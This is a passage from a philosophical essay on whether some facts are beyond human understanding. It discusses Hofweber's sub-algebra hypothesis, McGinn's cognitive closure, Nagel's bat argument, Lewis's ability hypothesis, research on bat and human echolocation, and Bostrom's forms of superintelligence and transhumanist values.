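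He considers a similar worry about honeybees, which may not have concepts at all, and replies that it changes little, because bees, people and superior beings would still lie on one scale. Whatever beings higher on the scale could represent would be ineffable for those lower down. But the dispute is about whether humans are just another point on that scale.

Hofweber also has an argument that involves no animals. A language with a finite vocabulary and sentences of finite length has only countably many sentences, so they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The real numbers are uncountable, so no such numbering could include them all. For each real number there is the fact that it is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences. But in this simple form, the argument concerns only missing objects. For any particular number, a helpful being could supply a name, and then people could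 state the fact. Without a further step, the argument doesn't give Hofweber facts that pass his own test.

### Understanding a question but not its answer

Daniel Dennett's objection concerns step 2, the likeness between people and other animals. McGinn had written that what is closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and that what is open to people may be closed to the monkey, which cannot grasp the concept of an electron. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, replied that the monkey cannot understand questions about electrons either: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People do understand the questions that McGinn believes they cannot answer, and McGinn discusses them at length. Dennett therefore asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

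Dennett added that two of McGinn's allies, Chomsky and Fodor, had praised the human ability to parse an unlimited number of grammatical sentences. He argued that if people can understand all the sentences of their language, they should be able to understand the ones that solve the problem of free will. In a later book, quoted in Demircioglu's *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, he imagined a library containing every possible book, one of which must be the best short English account of the solution.

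The library must contain the best English book on free will, but that book might still be wrong. If the solution needs a structure that English lacks, no volume contains it. Dennett's argument works only if human language can express the solution, which defenders of ineffable facts deny.

In 2003, Uriah Kriegel turned Dennett's remark about the monkey into a theory of questions, which Bevandić (2017) describes in detail in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*. Rats don't grasp trigonometry, but it poses no problems for them, because to have such a problem they would already need some understanding of the subject. Kriegel then argued that understanding a question always involves understanding its possible answers. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know the answer, but knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not. For Kriegel, the set of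 possible answers defines a question, so nobody can fully understand a problem without being able to conceive of something that would solve it.

In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Erhan Demircioglu replied with several counterexamples, which Bevandić reports. A small child can understand a question about where something is, even though some possible answers involve the theory of relativity. A person who can count only to ten, and who knows kilograms but not pounds, can still ask what John weighs. A colour-blind person can ask what it is like to see red.

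The examples of the child and the counter show that people can understand a question without understanding every possible answer. This refutes Kriegel's claim if he meant it strictly. But both could learn what they lack, so neither meets Dennett's demand for a creature that could never understand the answer. The colour-blind person might meet it, though Dennett denies that seeing red for the first time would teach anyone a new fact.

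Demircioglu's other defence of the analogy doesn't depend on the ability to understand questions. He separates linguistic closure, where a creature can't grasp a property because it can't understand questions about it, from non-linguistic closure, where understanding questions is irrelevant. A colour-blind animal's inability to detect redness isn't due to a failure to understand questions about redness, and a dog's ability to smell doesn't come from an ability to ask about smells. Since humans are biological creatures too, they may also be non-linguistically closed to some properties, however many questions they can ask. The difference Dennett and Kriegel pointed to between people and animals is therefore irrelevant to this kind of closure.

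This is a good answer to their objection, but it proves less than Hofweber wants. Demircioglu compares the argument to the philosopher Thomas Reid's inference that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they are lit by the sun and have moons. The argument is meant to make human closure a plausible possibility, whereas Hofweber wants to show that we should expect ineffable facts. The examples are also about perception. People cannot see X-rays, but they can represent them accurately with film and physics. An animal's colour-blindness is a reason to think that some experiences are closed to people, but a much weaker reason to think that some facts are.

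Dennett and Kriegel object that people can in principle understand the answer to any question they can ask. Even if they are right, some facts may not answer any question people can ask. As Demircioglu notes, humans could understand the answers to all the questions they can formulate and still be unable to understand other things.

### Questions that people cannot ask, or can ask only badly

McGinn later made this gap his main subject. In *Interrogative Closure*, he argues that people may be unable even to ask some questions, because they may lack the concepts needed to ask them. He thinks many animals can wonder about things. An animal might wonder what the sun is but be unable to ask what explains the sun's movements, and neither thinking harder nor being taught would enable it to ask. McGinn thinks it would be biologically odd if humans were the one species able to ask every question.

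This restores the analogy in a form that Dennett's reply doesn't address. He argued that the monkey differs from people because it isn't baffled, but people wouldn't be baffled either by a question they couldn't ask. If there were thousands of such questions, human life would seem just as it does now.

McGinn also describes a milder condition, in which people can ask only a confused version of the right question. Children do this when they ask why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. He suspects that adults do it when they ask how the mind "depends on" the brain, because they have taken the phrase from cases such as weather patterns, where its meaning is clear. If so, they could be baffled by a question and still be unable to understand the answer, because the answer belongs to a better question that they cannot formulate.

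That would meet Dennett's challenge, except that nobody could tell it apart from ordinary ignorance. McGinn says that nothing signals this sort of closure. He also says that finding the right question often takes genius, which implies that people have sometimes found it after a long search or a long period of not seeing it. Bevandić proposes the name "conceptual closure" for a lack of concepts that later discoveries might supply, perhaps during work on another problem. A badly asked question is evidence that people currently lack a concept, but it would take more evidence to show that they could never acquire it.

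### How ineffable facts could stay hidden

If ineffable facts exist, it is surprising that people never run into them. People couldn't represent such a fact, but they might still come across it in other ways. Hofweber imagines someone who opens a door, looks inside and can say nothing but "wow", because no human concept fits what is there. Scientists might also regularly work on a problem until they recognise that its answer is beyond what they can represent. Neither seems to happen.

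Hofweber explains this with an analogy to the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …). A set of numbers is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. The integers are closed under addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not under division, since 1 divided by 2 is not an integer. The rational numbers, which include all the fractions, are closed under division too, except by zero. The integers form a sub-algebra of the rationals because they are a subset of the rationals and are closed under the first three operations.

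Hofweber tells this story from the point of view of an integer, but it works as well with people. Suppose some people speak a language that has a name for every integer and words for adding, subtracting and multiplying, but no other words about numbers. They can ask and answer every question like 7 − 4 or 8 × 3. Infinitely many fractions lie between any two of their numbers, but no calculation they can do will lead them to one. It will seem obvious to them that the integers are the only numbers. If they were given ½, they could reach 1½ by adding and ¼ by multiplying, but never ⅓. Division would let them reach every fraction.

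According to the sub-algebra hypothesis, the facts that humans can represent form a closed part of a larger whole, just as the integers are closed under addition and multiplication. Here the operations are steps such as going from an event to its cause, or from a fact to its explanation. If people can represent the cause of every event they can represent, and the explanation of every fact, then ordinary inquiry will never lead them to a fact they cannot represent. They will always be able to state the answer to questions such as why the sky is blue or who ate the apple, even if nobody ever finds out that it is correct. Such a system of representation would also be stable, because its users would have little reason to extend it.

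Hofweber allows exceptions, such as "What are all the ineffable truths?", a question people can ask but obviously can't state the answer to. He thinks the hypothesis matters most for questions about reality as a whole. People can ask whether everything is material and state both possible answers, but they might confidently choose the wrong one, much as the people in the example would deny that there are any numbers besides the integers.

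One reader, commenting on the second part of the essay, objected that people who can multiply can work out division just by asking what number, multiplied by 2, gives 1. Hofweber's longer paper rules this out by stipulating that the language has no variables, so nobody in the example can ask about an unknown number. Human languages do have words like "something" and "what number", which give people a way to find such gaps. It isn't reliable, though, because even the people in the example, if they were able to ask, could conclude that no number gives 1 when doubled.

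The squirrel analogy raises a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Suppose the crisis forces a café under the window to close and the crumbs stop coming. The squirrel can represent the lack of crumbs but not its cause, so the facts it can represent are not closed under causes. It doesn't notice, presumably because it never looks for such causes, but people look for them all the time. If people were in the squirrel's position, they should keep meeting events whose causes they could not represent. The sub-algebra hypothesis explains why they don't by making the human position unlike the squirrel's. The analogy therefore doesn't support the hypothesis, whose support has to come from how well it explains the absence of ineffable facts from inquiry.

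If no facts were ineffable, that would explain the absence just as well. Hofweber prefers his hypothesis because the alternative requires luck. Squirrels can represent only some facts, and humans would just happen to be able to represent all of them. (He also explores a third possibility, that no fact is ineffable for humans and that this is no accident.) How much luck this would take depends on how minds improve. If they improve little by little without end, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans could already represent every fact. If a single ability is enough to represent every fact, any species that acquired it would be able to do so, and luck would hardly matter.

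### Faster, larger and better minds

Writers on artificial intelligence make the same comparison with a machine instead of an alien. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain, and he distinguishes three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions.

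Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". He writes elsewhere that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one. A mind that ran at that speed would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. By Bostrom's definition, a person with enough time could do the same thinking, so the difference is one of degree.

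A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. It is good at problems that its members can divide among themselves, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Its advantage over humans is also one of degree, since a large enough and well enough organised group of people could match it. It may be that no one in the group would understand the whole result, but the same is true of the discovery of the Higgs boson.

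A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, it could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the things they can do. Bostrom models this on the gap between humans and other animals, and on the gap between people who have a certain mental ability and people who lack it. Of the three forms of superintelligence, only this one needs a difference of kind. If more time or more colleagues would let people do what the machine does, then speed or numbers would be enough to describe its advantage. *Building Safer AGI* adds that engineers could limit a machine's hardware so that it runs no faster than a human mind, and it might still be superintelligent in quality.

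The words "in practice" leave some doubt even here. Remembering one more item is enough to reveal the pattern in ABAB. A machine that could hold hundreds of items in memory at once might find patterns that no person could see unaided, and it might seem qualitatively smarter when the underlying difference was memory.

Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach". This is a reasonable claim about what such systems could get done, but it doesn't extend to what they could think. Our ape ancestors, for example, never did algebra, though they gave rise to creatures who do.

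Some definitions of superintelligence do not require a difference in kind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as outperforming large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, with a significant difference in a general performance score. A machine could meet that standard by being fast, tireless and very well informed.

A superior machine could be unpredictable to people without being incomprehensible to them. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody could predict exactly what a smarter system will do, because a person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be just as smart. A chess beginner cannot predict a master's moves either, but can often see the point of them afterwards. Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability and incomprehensibility differ, but also quotes a stronger idea, that a machine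 might win by means that people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them". The supporting example is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth. The gap between those humans was very large, but it was one of degree, since a child born in the tenth century and raised in the twentieth would have learned what the other children learned.

### Whether the step from ape to human can happen again

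The best reason to think that some thoughts are beyond humans is that nothing about the human brain looks like an upper limit. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the brain as a specific organ with limits on its number of cells, energy, signalling speed, memory and reliability. Other possible minds, biological or artificial, would be free of some or all of these limits. Bostrom, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth, argues that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because they filled that role by getting there first. Evolution had no need to make them any better suited to it. It would be strange if a species barely able to start a civilisation could also think every possible thought.

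According to *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's summaries, Bostrom also believes that humans owe their dominant position to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities. If a small change made that much difference once, another might do so again. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The ape-to-human case is a poor basis for such a rule because it is a single case, and the results were far out of proportion to the change.

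These arguments make it very likely that minds much better than human ones could exist. They don't show that such minds would differ from ours in kind, because cells, energy, speed and memory are all resources. More resources would produce a difference in kind only if they brought some new form of representation that people couldn't make up for with time and paper.

The best case for a threshold is in Dennett's *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). He calls the argument from analogy "pseudo-biological" because it ignores the most important biological fact, which is that only humans have language. Through language, each human brain benefits from the work of all the others. He thinks this takes humans off the scale that ranks the pig above the lizard, and makes comparing a human brain with a dolphin's almost beside the point.

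Dennett asks his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head, and they do it at once. A laboratory chimpanzee knows about men, ropes, climbing and dustbins, but Dennett doubts that it could combine them in this way without words to prompt it. He thinks every thought his lecture had prompted up to that point was very likely unavailable to any creature without language. People can also easily understand ideas that were unthinkable to the geniuses of their grandparents' generation. Once humans have language, they seem able to keep extending what they can think without further biological change.

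He places this in a history of minds with four levels. At the lowest level, natural selection acts on whole organisms, and the badly designed ones die. Creatures at the second level can learn by trial and error during their lives. Those at the third can try out actions in their heads first, to avoid the fatal ones. Creatures at the top level think with tools made by others, above all words.

This history is good evidence that language was an enormous step, but it also shows that minds had taken such steps before. Each level gave its creatures abilities that those below lacked, and nothing in Dennett's account rules out a fifth level. A threshold would defeat Hofweber's argument only if crossing it let a mind represent everything that anyone could represent, and a very large advantage over chimpanzees is not enough to establish that. Dennett accepts that some phenomena might forever be beyond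 human understanding, but argues that anyone who says this of a particular phenomenon should first examine the concepts people have recently developed. The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can come to understand anything that can be explained.

Both cases are less clear-cut if minds don't fall on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that outstanding performance on one kind of task doesn't guarantee broad ability, and that surprising errors don't rule out outstanding general intelligence. A mind could then represent things that humans cannot without ranking above humans, and it might miss things that any child can grasp. There would be no highest level for humans to have reached, and Hofweber's point about luck would apply to every mind, including the alien's.

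Hofweber's test suggests that a being with abilities beyond ours could provide useful evidence if it spoke a human language and tried to teach people what it knew. Each success would show that what it taught had always been within human reach. A failure would be harder to interpret, because more lessons might have worked.

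## What it is like to be a bat

Nobody can state a fact that humans cannot represent, since stating it would show that humans can represent it. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that people can still recognise that such facts exist "without being able to state or comprehend them". His example was a bat's experience, which he thought has a definite character.

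This was a side point in an article about the mind and the brain. Nagel's main claim was that physical theories of the mind leave out how experience feels. He concluded that nobody yet understands how such a theory could be true, not that all such theories are false.

### Why imagining sonar is not enough

In Nagel's sense, an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. The phrase refers to how things are for the creature itself, not to what its experience resembles. A robot that behaved just as people do but felt nothing would not be conscious in this sense, although Nagel allows that such a robot may be impossible.

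Nagel assumes that bats have experience because they are mammals. Most bats find their way by sonar. They make high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things about as precisely as people do by sight. Nagel chose bats because they are closely enough related to humans for most people to believe that they have experience, yet they have a sense that seems entirely foreign.

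A person can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. At best, they learn what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Imagination can only add to, subtract from or recombine what a person has already experienced, and Nagel argues that this cannot produce the experience of sonar in someone who has never had it. He adds that even someone slowly turning into a bat could not imagine beforehand what the later stages would be like.

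People can still form a rough idea of what a bat experiences. They can describe sonar as a way of perceiving what lies ahead in three dimensions, and suppose that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. Nagel thinks that each of these experiences also has a specific character that such general terms do not convey.

Nagel argues that one has to take up the bat's point of view to grasp that character. More than one individual can take up the same point of view in this sense. People can often understand each other's experiences because they are similar enough to adopt each other's point of view, but this gets harder the more they differ. Nagel says he has no access to the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, so the problem arises between humans too.

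Science usually gets around differences in point of view. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical event, because lightning is something apart from how it looks to humans. Physicists get closer to what lightning is by setting aside how it looks and sounds. But if they want to understand how lightning looks to someone, setting aside its look removes what they are trying to understand.

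Nagel argues that bat experience may have a specific character even if people can form only a general idea of it. He imagines Martians, with minds totally unlike ours, trying to work out what it is like to be human. They might get no further than "perception" and "appetite", and conclude that human experience has no more precise character than that. People know the Martians would be wrong because they know how specific their own experience is. Humans who drew the same conclusion about bats could be making the same mistake.

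The reversal shows that failing to conceive of something is poor evidence that it doesn't exist. It is not evidence that bats have rich experiences, since we know the Martians are wrong from our acquaintance with our own experience, and we have no such acquaintance with a bat's. Nagel also runs the reversal with intelligent bats, but they work less well than Martians because, as McGinn argues in *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?*, bats have all the human senses and one more, so as far as the senses go they already know what it is like to be human.

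Nagel thinks reflection on bats leads us to accept that there are facts humans could never grasp, even if the species lasted for ever, because human minds cannot form the necessary concepts. Hofweber calls such facts completely ineffable. Nagel distinguishes them from facts that humans might fail to learn only because the species dies out too soon. For example, there would still have been infinite numbers of different sizes if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them.

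### Having an experience and grasping a fact about it

Few people would dispute that humans cannot have a bat's experience. It doesn't follow that there are facts about the experience that humans cannot grasp, because people grasp plenty of facts about things they cannot undergo. To reach that conclusion, Nagel needs the premise that nobody can form a conception of an experience without taking up the point of view of the creature that has it.

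Nagel qualifies this premise in two ways. He says in a note that people may be able to take up a bat's point of view roughly or partially, and that their conception of its experience will then be rough or partial too. He also proposes an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts for describing experiences to beings who could never have them. It might explain to a person blind from birth something of what it is like to see, though he expects such explanations to reach a "blank wall" eventually. Comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" are little use, but the structure of an experience might be easier to convey. A blind person can learn, for example, that orange looks more like red than like blue.

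Nagel accepts that humans could state some facts about bat experience, perhaps many. The dispute is about whether anything remains after they have stated all they can, and whether that remainder is a fact. Goldstick holds that nothing remains (*In Defence of David Armstrong's Materialist Theory of Perception*). On this view, people know what it is like to be a bat if they know that echolocation informs it, without inference, of the shapes, sizes, directions and distances of nearby surfaces. Most readers will feel that this leaves out what Nagel was asking about. Goldstick replies that the felt qualities they have in mind do not exist.

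### A missing ability

A less drastic reply accepts that people lack something but denies that what they lack is a fact. The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Lessons in chemistry or physiology won't teach you what it is like to taste Vegemite, but tasting it will. Lewis says that tasting it gives you new abilities rather than a special kind of information. You can now recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether you would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

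Lewis credits the idea to Laurence Nemirow, who worked it out in 1979 and used it in a review of one of Nagel's books. The New Atlantis, an American journal, quotes Nemirow's version: "I understand the experience of seeing red if I can at will visualize red."

According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Lewis most probably uses "information" to mean the exclusion of possibilities. If you learn that it is raining, for example, you can rule out every way the world might be in which it is dry. On Lewis's view, someone who already knew all the physical facts about Vegemite could not rule out any more possibilities about its taste by eating some. They would learn that they were now tasting it, but they had not been missing this fact before, because it wasn't true until they ate some.

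To show how this is possible, Lewis imagines a machine with two parts. One part stores what people tell it and reasons from that information. The other makes a template of each pattern people show it, and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine may be unable to make a template from a description alone, so it could hold a full description of a pattern and still not recognise it. When someone then shows it the pattern, it gains a template but no new information. Lewis suggests that people "might be rather like that".

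A human who knew everything about bat sonar would then resemble a machine that has a complete description but no template. The human might never acquire the template, but could still learn every fact. In Boudry and colleagues' terms, people could have representational access to the bat's experience without imaginative understanding of it. Lewis says something similar when he adds that the machine lacks information "in usable form".

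Philosophers have raised two objections to the ability view. Some argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge, so gaining an ability would still mean learning a fact, though *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* suggests that Lewis can answer them. Paul Raymont argues that a person could be able to recognise an experience without knowing what it is like. He appeals to an old puzzle about whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere by looking. *The Ability Hypothesis* (2016) defends Lewis and Nemirow against him on empirical grounds.

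The ability view shows that Nagel's conclusion doesn't follow from the failure of imagination alone, because a missing ability would explain that failure equally well, but it gives less reason to think he is wrong. Lewis says that a materialist dare not admit a further kind of information, since "that would be defeat". Someone who isn't already a materialist needs another reason to believe that the physical description leaves no possibility open.

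In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) is willing to grant Nagel as much ineffability in practice as he likes, but wants an argument before granting any in principle. The imagination argument supports ineffability in principle only with the premise about points of view, and Nagel says only that this premise seems true "in our present state of understanding".

### What a bat's brain can reveal

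Kathleen Akins, a philosopher at Simon Fraser University, questioned whether bats have a point of view for humans to miss. In her 1993 essay "What is it like to be boring and myopic?", she sets Nagel's puzzle aside and asks what neuroscientists have learned about echolocation. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* quotes the essay at length and disputes it.

Akins argues that a bat probably doesn't experience a world of objects through its sonar and may have no point of view at all. She rejects the popular idea that it hears a three-dimensional scene much like the one humans see. She imagines a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", sitting in the bat's head before a panel of dials. The dials show a target's direction, range and value as food, and the bat's flying speed. Each dial corresponds to a region of the bat's auditory cortex. A simple control system could turn these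 readings straight into wing movements, without a pilot who pictures the surroundings. Akins presents her conclusion as a reasonable reading of the evidence, not as proof.

If she is right, Nagel's reasoning could be valid and still not apply to bats, because there would be no fact about what their sonar is like. But much of the evidence suggests that bats do keep track of objects. When a moth dodges at the last moment, a bat continues the final phase of the attack or returns to the approach rather than starting its search again, as if it remembered what it was chasing. Bats can tell trees with needles from trees with broad leaves by their echoes. When experimenters put an obstacle in a flight corridor, bats changed their calls and paths, then gradually stopped reacting, presumably because they had learned where it was.

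Studies of how bats process echoes also count against the idea that echolocation is like reading dials. An echo from a moth one metre away returns after about six thousandths of a second. Simmons (1989), in *Acoustic-Imaging Computations by Echolocating Bats*, reports that the big brown bat works out a target's distance from this delay and its shape from the echo's frequencies, which indicate how far apart in depth the target's parts are. The bat then combines the shape and distance in a single image. Popular Science's *Bat echolocation could help us understand ADHD* describes a later experiment in which researchers recorded brain activity in bats flying around obstacles. Cells in a region called the superior colliculus encoded the obstacles' positions in three dimensions.

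Bats can also see. The little brown bat, the species Akins focuses on, can distinguish moving stripes equivalent to objects about 4 millimetres wide, and microbats in general seem to use trees, fences and rocks as landmarks. So even if a bat's sonar worked like a set of dials, the bat might still have a point of view through its eyes.

All this makes Akins's picture of a bat that doesn't represent objects unlikely. It doesn't settle whether bats feel anything, because a brain can represent an object without any accompanying experience. People with blindsight, a condition that can follow brain damage, respond to things they say they cannot see. The research can still provide much of the objective phenomenology that Nagel wanted, by showing which differences a bat can detect. Things that an animal can tell apart may well seem different to it, and a difference it cannot detect plays no part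 in its experience.

Akins makes a better argument in another essay, "A Bat Without Qualities", summarised in Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts*. Akins challenges the assumption that experience divides into what it represents, which science can describe, and a pure feel, which science cannot. Nobody can say what would be left of the experience of a busy street after taking away everything it represents, even though the division seems easy to make for a single musical note or a patch of red light on a white wall. If people can't make the division in their own case, they have little basis for saying what a complete science of bats would leave out, or for saying that it would leave out nothing.

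### People who hear silent objects

Nagel wrote that bat sonar is unlike any sense that humans have. Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon, in *Human Echolocation*, argue that people are more like bats than this suggests. Many blind people click their tongues or tap a cane and listen to the echoes, and some can ride a bicycle this way. Nagel suggested in a note that anyone who knew what this ability was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

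In 1944, Michael Supa and colleagues asked blind people and blindfolded sighted people to walk towards a large board. They signalled when they first detected it, and again when they were as close as they could get without touching it. The blind participants noticed the board from several feet away and stopped within a few inches. After about thirty trials, the sighted participants were about as accurate. The experimenters then reduced what participants could hear, first by having them walk in socks, then by giving them earplugs, and finally by playing noise into their ears. By the end, every participant walked into the board on every trial, which shows that they had been relying on sound.

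Later experiments tested finer judgements, mostly with blindfolded sighted people. Lawrence Rosenblum and colleagues found that participants could estimate the distance of a wall three to twelve feet away, and did better if they could move while listening. Steven Hausfeld and colleagues held shapes 25 centimetres from participants' faces, and after brief training they could tell circles, squares and triangles apart more often than chance. In a similar test, Schwitzgebel got nine out of ten right. These shape results show that ordinary hearing carries more spatial information than people suppose, but they don't measure how much an experienced blind echolocator can detect.

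It is much less clear what echolocation feels like, even to the people who do it. One of the two blind participants in Supa's study was sure that he detected obstacles through sensations in his forehead and that sound only distracted him. He changed his mind after a long series of trials and several collisions. His original belief was so common that people used to call the ability "facial vision". In a 1986 study, many participants still reported pressure on the face even though they knew that the information came from sound. Eight blind people interviewed at length for a 2001 study instead described a sense of openness or of a presence in space that was neither hearing nor touch.

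Schwitzgebel and Gordon think that the human experience of echolocation is usually auditory and that people misjudge it. Schwitzgebel is less sure than Gordon, because he cannot tell whether he really hears the wall beside him. If people can be this wrong about their own echolocation, having an experience doesn't guarantee that we accurately know what it is like. This weakens the contrast between bats' experience, which we supposedly cannot know, and our own, which we supposedly can.

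These experiments suggest that part of the gap between humans and bats is one of degree, since sighted people narrowed it with thirty trials of practice. They don't show that practice would close it. A bat can detect and catch an insect in half a second, and nobody knows whether a person's experience of echoes becomes more like a bat's as the person improves. Researchers could use brain recordings to check whether the superior colliculus, which all vertebrates have, codes space in blind echolocators as it does in flying bats. A close match would show that the two brains process echoes similarly. Concluding that the echoes also feel similar would require assuming that similar processing produces similar experience, and Nagel's complaint was that nobody understands why it should.

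### Ways of living that nobody has imagined

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom applies a similar thought to whole ways of living. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. A chimpanzee cannot know what a human life is like, and Bostrom suggests that the human make-up likewise "may foreclose whole strata of understanding and mental activity". He distinguishes such fundamental barriers from inconveniences, such as forgetting to buy milk or never becoming fluent in a language learned as an adult.

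Bostrom also wonders what great artists might have become with much longer lives. Perhaps they would have turned into rigid old men who talked only about their youth, but if they had stayed healthy and vigorous, they might have reached a maturity people today can barely imagine. He concludes that there is a serious possibility of "something very precious outside the human sphere", and that this is a reason to develop the means to go there and find out.

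Nagel wrote about what it is like to have a particular kind of experience, whereas Bostrom also considers understanding, maturity and anything else that might make a life go well. Bostrom also treats the limits of human nature as something people might change. Someone considering such a change still could not imagine the result beforehand, just as a person turning into a bat could not. After changing, they might be unable to explain it to people who had not changed.

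Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on there being facts that humans cannot grasp. If Lewis is right, people who had changed in this way would know what their new experiences were like by having new abilities, and those experiences could be just as valuable. The argument does need a reason to expect that some of the things people cannot imagine are good, and the example of the bat doesn't provide one, because sonar might be dull. The comparison with chimpanzees seems to help because most people think a human life is richer than a chimpanzee's, but humans make that judgement by human standards.

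The claim that something precious *might* lie beyond the human range is modest enough to withstand this objection. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, argues more boldly that some posthuman ways of being would be very worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings. Blackford, in *Destiny and Desire*, points out that any such change is hard to judge because radical enhancement would alter the values by which people later assessed it. If they were glad afterwards, that might show only that they had acquired new tastes. Rubin (2009), a critic of transhumanism, argues that rebuilding humanity would change the meaning of even familiar aims, such as health and long life, in ways that people cannot now comprehend.

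Rubin and Bostrom therefore agree that people cannot foresee what such lives would be like, and this ignorance alone does not support either position over the other. One way to connect unimagined goods to people's present values is to say that something is good for a person if they would want it once they fully understood it. Something could then be good for people now even though none of them can picture it. But this works only if understanding it would reveal what people already cared about rather than replace those concerns with new ones. A chimpanzee that came to understand opera might want to hear more of it, but it would be hard to say whether opera had been good for the chimpanzee all along.

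## McGinn's claim that humans cannot explain consciousness

Nagel hoped that new concepts might one day help people understand how a brain could produce experience. McGinn, a British philosopher strongly influenced by Nagel, argued in 1989 that people will never understand this. He believes consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation, perhaps quite a simple one, that human minds cannot reach. His claim is unusually easy to examine because he identifies something specific that humans cannot explain, which most arguments for human limits don't do.

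### Why abilities might bring limits

McGinn built on a more general argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky divides questions into problems, which human minds have the capacity to solve, and mysteries, which they don't. An unanswered question may be either. For example, how parents pass traits to their children was a problem even before anyone knew about DNA, because people turned out to be able to solve it.

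Chomsky (2013), in *What Kinds of Creatures Are We?*, borrows from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce the idea that the mind provides a limited range of "admissible hypotheses". The limit is useful, because someone who had to consider every possible explanation would never arrive at a good one. But it also means people will never think of some explanations, and Chomsky expects there are questions they will never think of either. He asks why anyone would treat the brain differently from other organs. The gut has its own nervous system, with 100 million nerve cells in the small intestine alone, and nobody doubts that its structure suits it to some tasks and rules out others.

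Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, gives more examples. The genes that enable humans to grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings. Rats cannot learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train. A mystery for one species may be easy for another. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments. Chomsky thinks people should be grateful for their limits, because a mind without built-in structure would have no abilities. He calls this a truism, but in remarks on chomsky.info (2020), he said that people should push against their limits while trying to discover by experiment where those limits are.

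Fodor called a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation significantly restricts what it can believe. He thought every mind must be bounded in this way, because things without structure, such as bricks, have no beliefs, and he found it hard to see how a mind could have a structure that didn't restrict its beliefs. Vlerick (2014) explains in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that Fodor also held that every basic concept is innate, even "proton". On this view, people can form new concepts only by combining innate ones, and Fodor saw no guarantee that these would be enough for a true science.

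Vlerick accepts that biology restricts how people can represent the world, but denies that it must restrict what they can represent. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses a pair of coordinates, and the other repeatedly divides space into smaller frames. Even if neither can use the other's method, both can locate the same point as precisely as they like.

This shows that Chomsky and Fodor's conclusion doesn't follow from their premises. But Vlerick chose two methods that are about equally powerful, so the example doesn't show that a missing form of representation is always harmless. Hofweber's speakers, who could name only whole numbers, had no roundabout way to name ½. Even the method of frames can't pick out every point exactly. If the creature always divides the side of a frame into ten equal parts, it can get as close as it likes to a point one third of the way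 across, but no finite list of frames will specify that point exactly. We therefore need to look at particular cases, and McGinn offers one.

### The property that explains consciousness

Brains are conscious and kidneys are not, so McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, infers that brains have some natural property, which he calls P, that accounts for the difference. He compares consciousness with life. Even someone who had no idea how life arose from lifeless matter should expect a natural explanation rather than a miracle. McGinn asks whether humans could ever form the concept of P. He thinks they could look for it in two places, consciousness and the brain.

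People know their own consciousness by introspection. Someone with a toothache is directly aware of the pain, but not of how the pain depends on nerve cells. McGinn argues that attending to the pain, however carefully, would not reveal that connection.

Perception has the opposite limitation. Someone looking at a living brain can see its shape, colour and texture, but not what its owner is experiencing. McGinn asks readers to imagine a perceptible property that would make it clear why the brain is conscious, and predicts that they will fail, just as they would for a rock. He thinks this is because the senses present things as laid out in space, whereas conscious states don't seem to consist of smaller processes in space. By contrast, we can understand why water is liquid from how its molecules are arranged and move, because both the liquid and the molecules are in space.

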